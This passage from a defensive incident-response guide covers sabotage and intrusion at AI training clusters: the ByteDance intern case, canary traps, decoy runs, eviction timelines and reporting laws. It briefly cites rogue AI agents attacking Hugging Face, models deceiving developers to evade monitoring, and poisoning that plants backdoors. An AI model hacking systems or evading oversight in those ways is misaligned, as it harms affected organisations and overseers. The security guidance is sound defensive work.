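ByteDance sued the intern after the dismissal. Company insiders told 凤凰网 that ByteDance had first left discipline to the intern's university, then sued because the intern kept denying responsibility, blamed another intern and complained to the police of slander. The company demanded 8 million yuan in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024). Insurance Journal (2024) noted that suing an intern for such a sum is unusual in China. The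 court awarded 500,000 yuan for breach of contract, and the intern also had to forfeit all wages, according to ifeng's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report based on the ruling. The court rejected the larger claim and the demand for an apology, 凤凰网科技 adds. A ruling on breach of contract doesn't settle which of the technical allegations are true.

People Matters' *ByteDance sues intern for $1M over AI sabotage* does not explain how the company identified the intern, beyond reporting that the disruptions prompted an internal review. The details come from former colleagues, of whom three gave their names according to 凤凰网科技 and five according to an article on 虎嗅网. By their account, retold in another 虎嗅网 article, an engineer was examining a machine that kept malfunctioning at 6:45 a.m. on 30 July. The engineer looked beyond the team's own code to the installed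 software and found that someone had altered a standard library. Login records showed that, apart from the machine's owners, only the intern had used it. That same day a manager asked the intern why, and the intern replied that it was just to study the code. On 31 July colleagues found files in the intern's personal directory that matched the faults of the previous months. The intern recalls losing access to every company system, including the messaging app, soon after being found out.

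If this is accurate, the team needed about a day after finding the altered code to identify a suspect and find supporting files, using only records. Watching the attacker would have added little. The team had lost the previous two months because it was looking for a fault and had no reason to examine anyone's logins. Wu, writing for TechNode in October 2024, cites a Chinese report that a specialist machine-learning team had also failed to find the cause.

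The manager's question gave the intern a chance to empty the directory before anyone looked inside. Copying the directory first would have removed that risk and taken almost no effort.

A login record shows only that someone used the intern's account, and files in a directory show only that someone with permission put them there. The colleagues describe an attacker who could rewrite system files and forge their dates, and such a person could also have planted files in somebody else's directory. The intern admitted stopping a colleague's jobs, which makes a complete frame-up hard to believe but doesn't establish who made the subtler changes. Dated backups showing the files there since the spring would be much stronger evidence.

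### Giving suspects different information

When records narrow the search to several people but no further, investigators can give each suspect a slightly different piece of information and see which version the attacker acts on. This technique, called a canary trap, is one of the few that require the attacker to still be active.

Suppose three people could have used the engineer's account. The security lead mentions to each of them separately that a routine check on Thursday will cover a certain part of the dataset, naming a part that contains a different third of the 340 altered shards each time. If someone restores the original text in only one of those groups on Wednesday night, suspicion falls on the person who heard about that group. An attacker who restored one group for unrelated reasons would also cast suspicion on one of the three, so the lead repeats the test with the groups reassigned.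 The chance of the same person coming up every time by luck is one in three over two rounds and one in nine over three.

The test can also mislead if an innocent suspect mentions the check to a colleague. If the attacker is reading everyone's messages, all three groups may change, which would suggest that none of the three suspects is the culprit. A lack of reaction doesn't prove anything, and a cautious attacker may realise why people are suddenly talking about checks. The lead should also make sure that the checks take place as described, so that nobody has to lie to honest staff.

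Three rounds over six days would cost the engineer's company about $2.9 million if it delayed eviction solely for the test. That might be worth paying to identify an insider who would otherwise keep their job and their access. Paying it makes little sense if the suspect is an outsider, because the company can lock an outsider out without knowing who they are.

### When a suspect is on the response team

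Former colleagues believe that the ByteDance intern used the debugging meetings to stay ahead of the search. The anonymous report of December 2024 makes the same allegation. People Matters attributes the allegation to an internal investigation cited in the media, but the methods it lists closely resemble those in the anonymous claims, so its account may not be independent confirmation.

A suspect who suddenly loses their invitation to a daily meeting will probably guess why. It is safer to let the meeting continue with ordinary troubleshooting while a smaller group investigates separately. The company can also freeze code changes for everyone, which is normal when a run is in trouble and doesn't single anybody out. If the suspect administers the logs, the investigators need copies from a system the suspect can't reach, or help from outside the company.

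They should also avoid relying on evidence that only the suspect has handled. Rose and colleagues warn that someone could submit a misleading bad output to a tracing system to incriminate a contributor, and they assume in their own method that the people reporting bad outputs are honest. An insider on the response team would be well placed to do this. If the suspect supplies a bad output or log search, someone else should reproduce it before investigators use it to pursue another employee.

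### The risk of accusing the wrong person

Even accurate methods produce false accusations when they search through enough people or data. In Shan and colleagues' test on 1.28 million images, a tenth of which were poisoned, 99.1% precision meant the method flagged roughly 1,150 innocent images. One flagged document is therefore very weak evidence against whoever supplied it. Several hundred from the same supplier, and hardly any from the others, would be much stronger evidence.

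The same arithmetic applies to employees. Suppose 200 people can write to the company's storage and one of them is guilty. A search for odd night-time logins flags a guilty person 95% of the time and an innocent one 2% of the time. It will flag about four innocent people, so anyone it flags has about a one in five chance of being guilty. If a second, independent test with the same error rates also flags that person, the chance rises to about 92%.

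Records that point to the same person often aren't independent evidence. If a thief has taken over an engineer's account, the storage log, the login log and the record of the new SSH key will all show that engineer's name, because they identify only the account being used. Before confronting the engineer, investigators need at least one piece of evidence that a thief with the password couldn't have produced, and they need to collect it within employee-monitoring law.

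If the company can't confirm who used the account, it can still suspend storage access for everyone who might have, explain that the account is compromised, and replace their devices and keys. The engineer and several colleagues lose access for a few days, but nobody has to accuse the engineer of sabotage based on a log.

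## Watching under restrictions, and removing the attacker

A company can leave an intruder's access in place while removing most of what makes it dangerous. Each restriction gives the intruder another chance to notice the monitoring, so it makes sense to start with the least visible ones and add others only as the danger requires.

### Quarantined checkpoints and a decoy run

Silent quarantine reveals the least to the intruder. In the engineer's case, the company's release system would refuse requests for any checkpoint saved since 8 March, the earliest likely date for the edit to the data-loading library. The files would stay where they are with the same permissions, so an intruder browsing the storage would see no change. This keeps poisoned checkpoints away from users and other teams' models, but it doesn't prevent theft. It takes no chips and perhaps a day of one engineer's time. The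 intruder might notice colleagues complaining about refused requests, or see that nobody has opened a new checkpoint for two days. The automatic evaluations should therefore keep loading each checkpoint, even though nobody will use the results.

The company can also restart the real training on clean machines and leave the old run going as a decoy. This protects the release date. The clean cluster needs verified data, code rebuilt from reviewed source and a checkpoint from before the tampering. It can't share accounts, storage or a login system with the old cluster, because the intruder could use them to get in.

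The decoy costs less than it seems, because its 10,000 chips can't do trusted work before the eviction. The large new expense is the second cluster. Renting another 10,000 chips at the same price doubles the daily bill, but the company can keep the training it pays for. A company without a second cluster can still run the decoy and accept the delay.

Shrinking the decoy to 1,000 chips would save little, because the other 9,000 would still be untrustworthy. It would also make each training step take about ten times as long, which an intruder could see in the logs. Training a smaller model would restore the pace but produce smaller checkpoints.

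Staff behavior is more likely than the hardware to reveal that the run is a decoy. If the run crashes overnight and nobody restarts it until midday, the intruder may guess that nobody needs the result. Engineers therefore have to keep maintaining a run that the company intends to delete, and most of them can't be told why the best people have stopped discussing its loss curve. The intruder might also see terabytes of data moving to the new cluster, so the team should copy from backups that the intruder's accounts can't reach.

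### Harmless copies, false faults and a pretext for halting

A decoy run on real data still produces a real model, and this intruder has already downloaded two checkpoints. The company could swap each new checkpoint for a harmless file of the same size. A file of random numbers would fool an intruder who only looked at the file list, but not one who loaded the model. A slightly altered copy of a checkpoint the intruder already has would work normally and reveal almost nothing new. If that checkpoint contains the backdoor, the intruder could still test the trigger on it while the company recorded the session.

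Making a two-terabyte copy takes about half an hour at a gigabyte a second, and automating the swap takes a storage engineer about a day. An intruder could discover the swap by comparing the new file with the stolen one, or by noticing that the model had stopped improving. The same engineer can replace real passwords and keys with fake ones that open nothing and raise an alarm when someone tries them.

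Narrowing what an account can reach is riskier, because the intruder may run into the restriction. AWS's *Containment*, part of its incident response guide, distinguishes between blocking the source of an attack, the access it uses and the resource it targets. The intruder will notice a blocked source or account at the next login, but may take one unreliable storage directory for an ordinary fault if everything else works.

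Slowing a transfer is less conspicuous than refusing it. If the company limits all traffic leaving the cluster to one megabyte a second, a two-terabyte checkpoint takes 23 days to copy instead of 33 minutes. But an intruder who wants only the weights could discard the optimizer state and compress the rest, perhaps shrinking the file to a tenth of its size. The copy would then take just over two days, so the limit needs an automatic cut-off after, say, 20 gigabytes. Neither measure protects passwords, which are so small that an intruder can copy them almost instantly.

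The slow connection will also annoy honest researchers. Limiting only the suspect account would spare them, but the intruder could then try the same transfer from another account and discover that the slowdown is deliberate.

An open halt with a false explanation is the most conspicuous measure. It stops the poisoning and the production of new checkpoints, and it lets the team take machines away for copying. It adds little to chip costs, but it ends any chance of seeing the intruder test a live run. The company may not need to invent a hardware failure, because large runs break down so often that a real one will probably occur within hours, and the team can then be slow to restart. A three-hour stop would look normal, but after two days an intruder with administrator rights might check the hardware logs and find nothing that takes that long to repair.

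### How attackers behaved when defenders used deception

The best experiment on decoys gives some reason to think that false faults could work. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analysed the behaviour of 123 professional red teamers, whose job is to attack systems to test them. Each spent a day attacking a simulated office network of 50 real machines. For about half of them, the network also contained 50 decoys that answered scans like real machines but resisted every attack. Some participants in each group were warned that there might be deception on the network.

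Participants facing decoys aimed commands at an average of 23 real machines, against 32 for the others. Six of them showed evidence of stealing valuable files, compared with 13 without decoys, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The decoys still worked when participants were warned about deception. Participants with decoys who were warned targeted about twice as many decoys as those who weren't, and one complained of wasting a lot of time looking for the deception.

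Participants who faced decoys without being warned also got nearly three times as many failure messages from one popular attack as any other group, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think these participants kept retrying because they blamed themselves or their tools. An intruder whose download keeps failing might keep retrying for the same reason.

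However, those attackers were seeing the network for the first time, and the decoys had been there from the start. The engineer's intruder has known the cluster for at least two weeks and has downloaded checkpoints from it, so they would more easily recognise a sudden fault as a change. The red teamers also had nothing to lose by being caught.

An intruder who becomes suspicious can be harder to remove. In *It's Not Paranoia If They're Really After You*, Reeves and Ashenden asked ten offensive-security professionals to plan a route through a simulated network, then told them that it contained decoys. Four could no longer name a specific route, and the other six tended to choose longer ones. One participant said they would expect to be thrown out of such a network, so they would want another way back in. A study of ten people is only suggestive, but a clumsy restriction could clearly prompt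 an intruder to create footholds that the hunters haven't found.

Both experiments used office-style networks, which lack the loss curves, checkpoints and steady training pace that an attacker could check. Nobody appears to have tested whether a decoy run can fool an intruder on a training cluster, or for how long. A company should assume a decoy might fail within hours and have the eviction ready as early as possible.

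### Why removing one foothold at a time fails

Responders once removed each infected machine as they found it. This works against a computer virus but not against a human attacker, who can learn from each removal. Aldridge, then at the security company Mandiant, calls this approach "whack-a-mole" in *Remediating Targeted-threat Intrusions* (2012), and explains that the first removal shows the attacker which tools the defenders can recognise. The attacker then continues with different tools on a machine nobody suspects, while the defenders believe they have succeeded, often until an outsider tells them otherwise.

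The 2023 attack on Barracuda shows how quickly this can happen. Barracuda sells appliances that screen its customers' email. On 19 May it discovered that intruders had been breaking into them through a previously unknown flaw, and on 21 May it began sending out fixes meant to remove the intruders. Larsen, Palmisano and colleagues (2023), in *Barracuda ESG Zero-Day Vulnerability*, report that the intruders, whom Mandiant believes were spying for China, altered their malware by 22 May so that the fixes would not work properly. Over the next two days they attacked victims in at least 16 countries.

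Barracuda then told customers to replace compromised appliances. TechTarget's *Mandiant reveals new backdoors used in Barracuda ESG attacks* describes a program called Depthcharge, which the intruders rushed onto selected appliances after that advice. It could infect a clean replacement when the victim restored the old configuration from a backup, according to Vumetric's *Barracuda gateway attacks* (2023). The intruders also used passwords found in stored emails to log in to victims' webmail, which replacing the appliance did not prevent.

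Barracuda's haste was still partly justified. SecurityWeek's *Chinese APT Was Prepared for Remediation Efforts in Barracuda ESG Zero-Day Attack* reports that Mandiant found no newly compromised appliances after the patch of 20 May, and that the attack had reached only about 5% of appliances. Waiting would have left the other 95% exposed. Barracuda also had to work through customers who controlled their own networks, so it could hardly have evicted the intruders everywhere at once. An AI laboratory usually doesn't have this problem, because it controls its own cluster.

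Replacing credentials piecemeal is just as dangerous. Trivy is a security scanner that many developers run automatically on their code. Its maintainers at Aqua Security replaced stolen credentials around 1 March 2026, but some of the old ones kept working. Mondoo, a security company, explains that the replacement took a few days, and the attacker could have used a surviving credential in that time to steal the new ones. On 19 March the attacker published a malicious version of Trivy. Staff contained that attack in about three hours, but a timeline by Robert shows further compromised releases on 22 March.

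The same thing could happen at the engineer's company. Suppose it replaces the storage password on Monday and the key for its build system on Tuesday. If the build system can read the company's stored passwords, an intruder with the old key can collect the new storage password on Monday night.

These cases support the advice that the American NSA (2025) and partner agencies gave to organisations facing Chinese state-sponsored intruders. The advice, as NE Herald reproduces it, is to fully understand an intruder's access before taking any visible action. But Aldridge makes an exception when continued access does more harm than alerting the attacker would. If criminals are stealing cash from a bank almost in real time, the bank should act at once. The same exception applies to an intruder copying a frontier model's weights.

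### Removing everything at once

For organisations new to such attacks, Aldridge allows four to eight weeks of quiet preparation, followed by an eviction lasting 24 to 48 hours, often over a weekend. At $480,000 a day, the preparation would cost the engineer's company between $13 million and $27 million, more than retraining the model from scratch. Aldridge assumes that the defenders have poor records and that the attacker has been inside for years. Teams with experience and good visibility can use a shorter process, and a laboratory needs both to finish in days.

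The team starts by listing every known foothold and everything each one could have reached. CISA's *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise*, written for US agencies after a Russian espionage campaign, treats any credential seen on a compromised machine as at risk, and any system later opened with it as compromised. The list also has to cover every network that shares logins with the cluster, so if engineers use their office accounts for training, the eviction has to include the office network.

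Before touching any of these footholds, the team builds a replacement machine image from reviewed source and creates replacement keys on devices that have never connected to the cluster. Depthcharge is a good reason not to reuse old configuration files, since a startup script restored from backup could put the intruder back onto a clean machine. Old container images and checkpoint formats that can carry code pose the same risk.

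To evict the attacker, the team first disconnects the cluster from the internet and from the rest of the company. CISA warned agencies that this could last several days. That would severely disrupt an ordinary office, but a laboratory can tolerate it better because a training run doesn't need the internet. The team then ends all open sessions and revokes every old credential before issuing any new ones.

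Revoking every credential, even those that seem safe, protects against gaps in the investigation. The "Big Bang" at OPM failed to remove an intruder who was using a contractor's login that nobody suspected. A universal reset would have cancelled that login, but it would not have removed any separate malware the intruder had installed. Rebuilding every machine, even those that look clean, offers similar protection and is easier on a cluster than in an office because a cluster's machines are nearly identical.

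Even a thorough eviction can fail. An insider will receive new credentials unless the company withholds them, an unknown flaw may still be open, and an intruder may have a foothold at a supplier. Afterwards, somebody has to watch for strange connections, altered files and attempts to use old keys. Aldridge recommends containing any new sign of the attacker immediately, because the intruder now has few footholds and the defenders have a clean starting point. How long to keep watching depends on the attacker. Alder quotes CISA's warning that the Russian group had "demonstrated extreme patience with follow-on activity".

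### A 72-hour plan

The plan below for the engineer's company starts when the small response group agrees that somebody has tampered with the data. The group wants to learn whether the intruder has a foothold that the group's surviving records don't show. For each step, it sets a stop condition in advance, which is an event or time limit that ends the watch and starts the eviction. If a condition is met before the replacements are ready, the team disconnects the cluster immediately and finishes preparing while it is offline.

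| Hour | Action | Responsible | Stop condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | Copy logs and memory, and quarantine all checkpoints since 8 March | Security lead | The intruder is copying weights or deleting evidence |
| 2–6 | Limit outgoing traffic and test the automatic cut-off | Network engineer | The limit or the cut-off fails its test |
| 6–24 | Keep the run going as a decoy, swap new checkpoints for harmless copies and plant false keys | Storage engineer and run engineer | Someone unauthorised opens real weights, gains administrator rights or sends out 20 gigabytes |
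| 24 | Review what the watch has revealed | Executive, with the lawyer | The intruder has revealed nothing new, or the lawyer can't approve further watching |
| 24–44 | Build the clean image and new keys, and rehearse on a few isolated machines | Run engineer, with outside responders | The intruder adds footholds, attacks another organisation or seems to have noticed |
| 44–48 | Complete the list of footholds and take final copies of memory | Security lead | Hour 48, whatever the hunters still hope to learn |
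| 48–50 | Disconnect the cluster, end all sessions and revoke every credential | Network engineer | A credential can't be revoked, so the system it opens stays off |
| 50–62 | Rebuild all the machines and install the new keys | Run engineer | A machine that fails to match the clean image stays off |
| 62–70 | Try the old keys, compare every machine with the image and replay a stretch of training | Outside responders | Any old key works or the replay can't be explained, so the cluster stays offline |
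| 70–72 | Approve the remaining risk in writing, reconnect in stages and restart from the chosen checkpoint | Executive | Any sign of the intruder disconnects the cluster again |

The watch ends at hour 48, so the last four rows set the conditions for returning the cluster to service. Outside responders do the checking because people who have just spent twelve hours rebuilding machines are likely to overlook their own mistakes. Anyone who could have used the engineer's account gets no new access until the investigators clear them.

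The cluster does no trusted work for three days, which costs $1.44 million. Most of that cost would arise even without watching the intruder, because the company needs the first 44 hours to prepare the eviction. Watching during that time adds little cost. If the image and keys had been ready after 24 hours, waiting until hour 48 would cost an extra $480,000, and the executive would need a good reason to spend it.

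The timetable is an estimate, because no laboratory has published an account of removing an attacker from a training cluster. Rebuilding every machine in twelve hours is realistic only if the company already installs them automatically. If the work runs late, the cluster should stay disconnected and the restart should wait until the work is finished.

The company's missing February records remain a problem even if every check succeeds. The executive's written approval should state that nobody knows whether the intruder was active that month and name the person who will keep looking.

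## Reporting deadlines and legal limits on a quiet investigation

In the 72-hour plan, the watch can continue past hour 24 only if a lawyer approves it, and by then some reporting deadlines may already be running. Most reporting rules require a confidential notice to an authority, which a company can send from a clean device without alerting the intruder. Public disclosure usually ends the watch, because the intruder can read it.

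| Rule | What starts the clock | Deadline and recipient | Public? | Does tampering with an unreleased model count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Discovering a "critical safety incident" | 15 days, to the Office of Emergency Services; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if someone is in imminent danger | No | Generally only if it causes death or injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Determining, or having reason to believe, that such an incident has occurred | 72 hours, to an office in the Department of Financial Services; 24 hours for imminent danger | No | Same as California |
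| EU AI Act, under its code of practice | Learning of the model's involvement in a serious incident | 2 to 15 days, to the AI Office | No | Theft of weights probably does; quarantined poison probably doesn't |
| GDPR | Becoming aware of a breach of personal data | 72 hours, to the data protection authority; without undue delay, to people at high risk | Not the notice to the authority | Only if it affects personal data |
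| NIS2 | Becoming aware of a significant incident | 24 hours for a warning and 72 hours for a fuller notice, to a national authority | Usually not | Yes, if the company is covered and the loss is serious |
| Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | Deciding that the incident is material to investors | Four business days, to the US securities regulator | Yes | Yes, if material |
| US critical-infrastructure rule (CIRCIA), not yet final | Reasonably believing that a substantial incident has occurred | 72 hours, to CISA; 24 hours after paying a ransom | No | Depends on the final rule |

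A 48-hour watch fits inside these deadlines if the company sends the confidential notices on time. Suppose the engineer's company starts the plan on a Tuesday and decides the same day that the stolen checkpoints matter to investors. Its public filing is due the following Monday, after it has evicted the intruder and reopened the cluster. A watch of several weeks would be much harder to keep quiet.

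### California and New York

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Under the law, tampering with or stealing a model's weights is a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". A backdoor in a quarantined model has injured nobody, so the engineer's company would not have to report it to California. The training run is probably too small for the law to cover anyway. If each of the 10,000 chips does 400 trillion useful operations a second, the run would take about 289 days to reach the threshold.

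A developer must report a model that deceives it to evade controls or monitoring, even if no one is injured, when this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A laboratory might therefore have to report sabotage by its own model when it wouldn't have to report the same sabotage by an employee.

SB 53 didn't cover the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face either. Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called this a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had opposed the law but asked California to strengthen it after the attack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

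Even when there is nothing to report, SB 53 limits how a large developer can run a secret investigation. The developer must publish a safety framework that covers how it protects unreleased weights, and it risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it doesn't follow that framework. If the developer has promised in its framework to cut off intruders immediately, watching one could break the law. The developer also can't make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework. That ban probably doesn't cover blaming a slow restart on faulty hardware, but it might cover publicly describing the weights as secure while someone is copying them.

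The company also cannot impose complete silence on its response team. SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing these risks if they report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, to the state attorney general or a federal authority. The company needs to state that exception clearly in any secrecy instruction.

New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same injury requirement as California's but a much shorter deadline of 72 hours. That period can start as soon as the developer knows enough to believe that an incident has occurred, so postponing a formal finding doesn't extend the deadline. Neither state's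 reporting section lets a developer wait for an investigation to finish. Illinois has also enacted incident reporting for frontier models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

California and New York exempt incident reports from public-records requests, but officials can still share them within government. According to CalMatters (2025), California's reports go to legislators and the governor, possibly with trade secrets removed. SB 53 requires only a short, plain description of the incident, so the company can leave out which accounts it is watching.

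### The European rules

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. It presumes a model is in this group once its training exceeds 10²⁵ operations, which the engineer's run would reach on about its 29th day. A voluntary code of practice, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, gives developers who sign it two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

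The five-day category includes "(self-)exfiltration of model weights", which the code defines broadly enough to cover copying by an unauthorised person, so the intruder's two downloads would probably count. There is some doubt because the deadline applies when the model's "involvement" led to the breach, which describes an attack by a model better than the theft of one. Poison that never leaves quarantine looks more like what the code calls a near miss, where a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* lists the criteria for reporting among the questions the code leaves open.

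A company can report under the code before it knows who the intruder is. The first report covers the known events, harm and response, and the company can state what it hasn't yet established. It then sends updates at least every four weeks. Reporting isn't an admission of wrongdoing, although act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says it's not yet clear whether that will hold in practice. The Commission could enforce these duties from 2 August 2026, under the timetable in the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A separate duty in Article 73 of the Act applies only to providers of high-risk AI systems, as Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance* explains.

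The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) may apply even if the model isn't personal data. Training text scraped from the web contains many people's names, and altering or stealing personal data without authority is a breach. The company has 72 hours to notify the data protection authority unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk, and it can send the details in stages. If the risk to individuals is high, it must also tell them without undue delay, and those messages could easily reach the intruder. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring notice to the authority only for high-risk breaches. A company should plan for 72 hours unless its lawyer confirms that the change has taken effect.

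NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, covers cloud and data-centre providers among others, so whether it applies to a laboratory depends on what services the laboratory sells. For cloud providers, the EU's detailed rules treat an incident as significant if it could expose trade secrets or cause a direct loss above €500,000 (or 5% of annual turnover, if that is less). The intrusion in the engineer's case could meet either test. The company must send a first warning within 24 hours, a notice within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notice. Authorities can inform the public when necessary, after consulting the company, and the company may have to tell customers whose service is likely to suffer. The 24-hour warning should therefore say that the company is watching the attacker and explain why early publicity would do harm.

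### Investors and critical infrastructure in the United States

A 2023 Securities and Exchange Commission rule requires companies listed in the United States to disclose material cyber incidents on Form 8-K. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. A wasted week of computing might not be material for a very large company, but the theft of its best model probably would be. A private laboratory doesn't file the form, but its parent company does if it is listed.

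The four business days start when the company decides that the incident is material. The company can't watch the intruder for as long as it likes before deciding, because the rule requires a decision "without unreasonable delay" after discovery. As an example of unreasonable delay, the regulator described a board committee that deliberately postpones its meeting. The company can leave out technical details if disclosing them would hamper its response, but the intruder would learn from even a vague filing that somebody has noticed.

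The incident reporting rule for critical infrastructure is late. Congress passed the underlying law, CIRCIA, in 2022. In July, SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) reported that CISA hoped to finish the rule by September. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the rule was still awaiting White House review on 10 November. Until it takes effect, CIRCIA imposes no reporting deadline, but a company can report to CISA voluntarily.

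So many reporting rules overlap that 24 hours is too little time to work out which ones apply. *When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026) advises companies to list the reporting laws that apply to each AI system before an incident. For a training cluster, the list should also cover the data stored there, since exposure of personal data can trigger a reporting deadline even when damage to the model would not.

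### What law enforcement can ask for

Police or the FBI can ask a company to preserve records, leave an account open or delay telling customers. Fraser observed that investigators often encourage victims to help monitor intruders, because most cases depend on it. He added that the work can go on for months. An investigator's request doesn't suspend the company's reporting deadlines, and investigators "cannot provide protection from liability claims".

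A company can delay a Form 8-K only if the US Attorney General determines in writing that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The first delay can last up to 30 days. The Attorney General can extend it by another 30 and, in extraordinary national-security cases, by 60 more. Companies send their requests to the FBI, which expects a company to ask as soon as the company decides that the incident is material. A company that waits until the fourth day will probably have to disclose.

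Other laws give investigators more influence over messages to the public than over notices to regulators. California's data-breach law lets a company delay telling the people affected if police determine that telling them would impede a criminal investigation. Under the GDPR, authorities should also consider whether early disclosure would hamper an investigation, but companies have no general right to skip the 72-hour notice. The company should get any request to delay in writing, with an end date, and have its lawyer check which deadlines the request affects.

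American wiretap law also treats outsiders and employees differently. With the owner's permission, investigators can intercept a trespasser's communications on the victim's computers without a wiretap order. This exception doesn't cover anyone the owner knows has a contract allowing access. The company can't tell whether its engineer or a thief is using the suspect account, so investigators would be safer getting a court order before intercepting anything.

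### Monitoring employees

The company can usually examine its own storage and login logs, but reading staff messages or recording keystrokes is more intrusive. To justify this monitoring, American employers generally rely on staff consent through a workplace policy, or on the company's right to protect its systems. New York requires employers to give written notice of electronic monitoring when they hire someone. Fraser warned in 1997 that users might sue a site that monitored their accounts without telling them, and suggested a notice at login. Notifying everyone in advance also means the company doesn't have to warn the suspect during an investigation.

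European law is stricter about covert monitoring but doesn't rule it out. In *López Ribalda v. Spain* (2019), the European Court of Human Rights accepted a supermarket's hidden filming of its tills for ten days. The manager had found large, unexplained losses over several months, and the cameras covered only the checkout area. By analogy, the engineer's company would have a much better case for recording one account's activity on the cluster for 48 hours than for reading every engineer's private messages. National law may add requirements, such as consulting a works council, so the lawyer needs to know where each suspect works.

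### Harm to others while the company watches

Like NIST, Fraser warned that a company may be liable for attacks launched from a machine it knowingly leaves compromised. The company might be liable even if it shuts the intruder out. There were no clear precedents in 1997, and no court appears to have decided such a case about a training cluster. The risk is clearest when an intruder uses the cluster to attack other companies, as Berkeley's intruder did. A poisoned checkpoint that escaped quarantine could also harm a customer months later.

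The company's records might then count against it, because logs showing that it watched carefully also show that it knew about the intruder and could have acted. Destroying the logs would be far worse. The company needs a written reason for each decision to keep watching. It also needs an automatic cut-off that stops attacks on outsiders, because a plaintiff could reasonably ask why it let the intruder reach anyone else.

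### Warning others who use the same source

The engineer's altered shards were the company's own copies, so other developers may not be affected. If the poison had come from a public dataset or software library, others might be training on it too. Each day the company delayed warning them would put another $1.92 million of their computing at risk, assuming four of them had runs the size of the engineer's. The delay could also expose a model to enough poisoned documents to learn a backdoor, which reimbursing the developer wouldn't fix.

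SB 53 and the RAISE Act require reports to authorities but create no general duty to warn rival developers. Contracts with customers or suppliers may create a duty to warn. Fraser thought it "always important to inform affected parties as soon as possible", within the law.

An investigator would reply that the attacker may control the source's maintainers or read their messages. A warning to dozens of companies will probably leak, and the attacker could then abandon the accounts that would have revealed other footholds. A false alarm could also stop several expensive runs unnecessarily. Fraser noted that a company might be liable for damage, including reputational damage, if it circulated information about an attack involving another site.

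These are good reasons to limit what a warning contains, but they rarely justify withholding one after the company has confirmed the poisoning. The company can phone a named security contact at each affected developer, give the hashes of the bad files and ask them to quarantine those files quietly. It doesn't need to tell them that it is watching an intruder. If the source's maintainers may be compromised, it can warn the source's users first. The company can reasonably wait a few hours to check the hashes, but it shouldn't protect an investigation by letting other developers train for days on files it knows are poisoned.

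Other developers may also have the missing evidence, as OpenAI did when it contacted Hugging Face about its credentials. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 was designed to protect companies from liability for exchanging technical details of threats. Geller (2026) reports in *AI threats create 'urgent' need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* that in November 2026 infrastructure associations were still asking Congress to renew the act for another ten years, so a lawyer should check that the protection is in force before the company relies on it.

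## Deciding between halting and watching: a method with worked numbers

The engineer's company now knows what it can restrict, how it would evict the intruder and which notices it has to send. It still has to decide whether to watch the intruder or to disconnect the cluster, stop the run and start the eviction at once. The second option includes eviction because a halt alone would leave the intruder inside.

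### Mandiant's "strike zone"

The best-known rule for timing an eviction comes from Mandiant's *M-Trends* (2010), a report on intrusions by well-funded groups. A diagram plots the defenders' knowledge of the attack against time and marks a "strike zone" in the middle. Defenders who act too early miss footholds and have to start again. If they act too late, the attacker has spread so far that removal is slow and expensive. The right moment comes when the team has found all the compromised machines it can and can detect new ones. Until then, Mandiant advised, a victim might let the attackers continue without revealing that it has noticed them.

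*Incident Response & Computer Forensics, Third Edition* (Luttgens, Pepe and Mandia, 2014) devotes two chapters to the clean-up. A later edition of Mandiant's *M-Trends* shows why the firm's responders worried about acting early. In 2011 they found footholds on about 80 machines at a financial company, and any one of them would have let the attacker straight back in.

Mandiant had worked on hundreds of such intrusions, but it didn't publish how often early evictions failed compared with late ones. Its clients may also have had unusually hard cases. The rule is mainly about finding footholds, so it offers little guidance on how long to wait to identify the attacker.

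Waiting doesn't always fill the gaps in old records, either. At a law firm in the 2010 report, Mandiant monitored everything the attacker did for two months and learned their preferred methods. It never found out how they first got in, because the break-in happened more than a year before anyone told the firm, and the logs were gone. The engineer's company has the same problem with February.

Even Mandiant made exceptions. Aldridge's *Targeted Intrusion Remediation* gives the example of a company that would go out of business within a year if somebody stole one design. That company should restrict access to the design immediately and try to leave everything else alone. The same reasoning applies to the weights at a laboratory whose value lies mostly in one model.

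### How attackers react when defenders move

In 2023 the Finnish security company WithSecure revised Mandiant's advice in *The Forgotten Factor*, which describes three ways to time a response. Immediate action suits small incidents, such as one infected laptop. Best-effort action suits cases where the attacker is about to do serious damage, and the team accepts that it may miss something. In timed action, the team prepares first, which WithSecure thinks an experienced team with good monitoring can do within 72 hours of detection.

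Four considerations decide between them, in this order:

1. How quickly can the team see what the attacker does?
2. How much of the compromise has it found?
3. How close is the attacker to their goal?
4. How bad would it be if they reached it?

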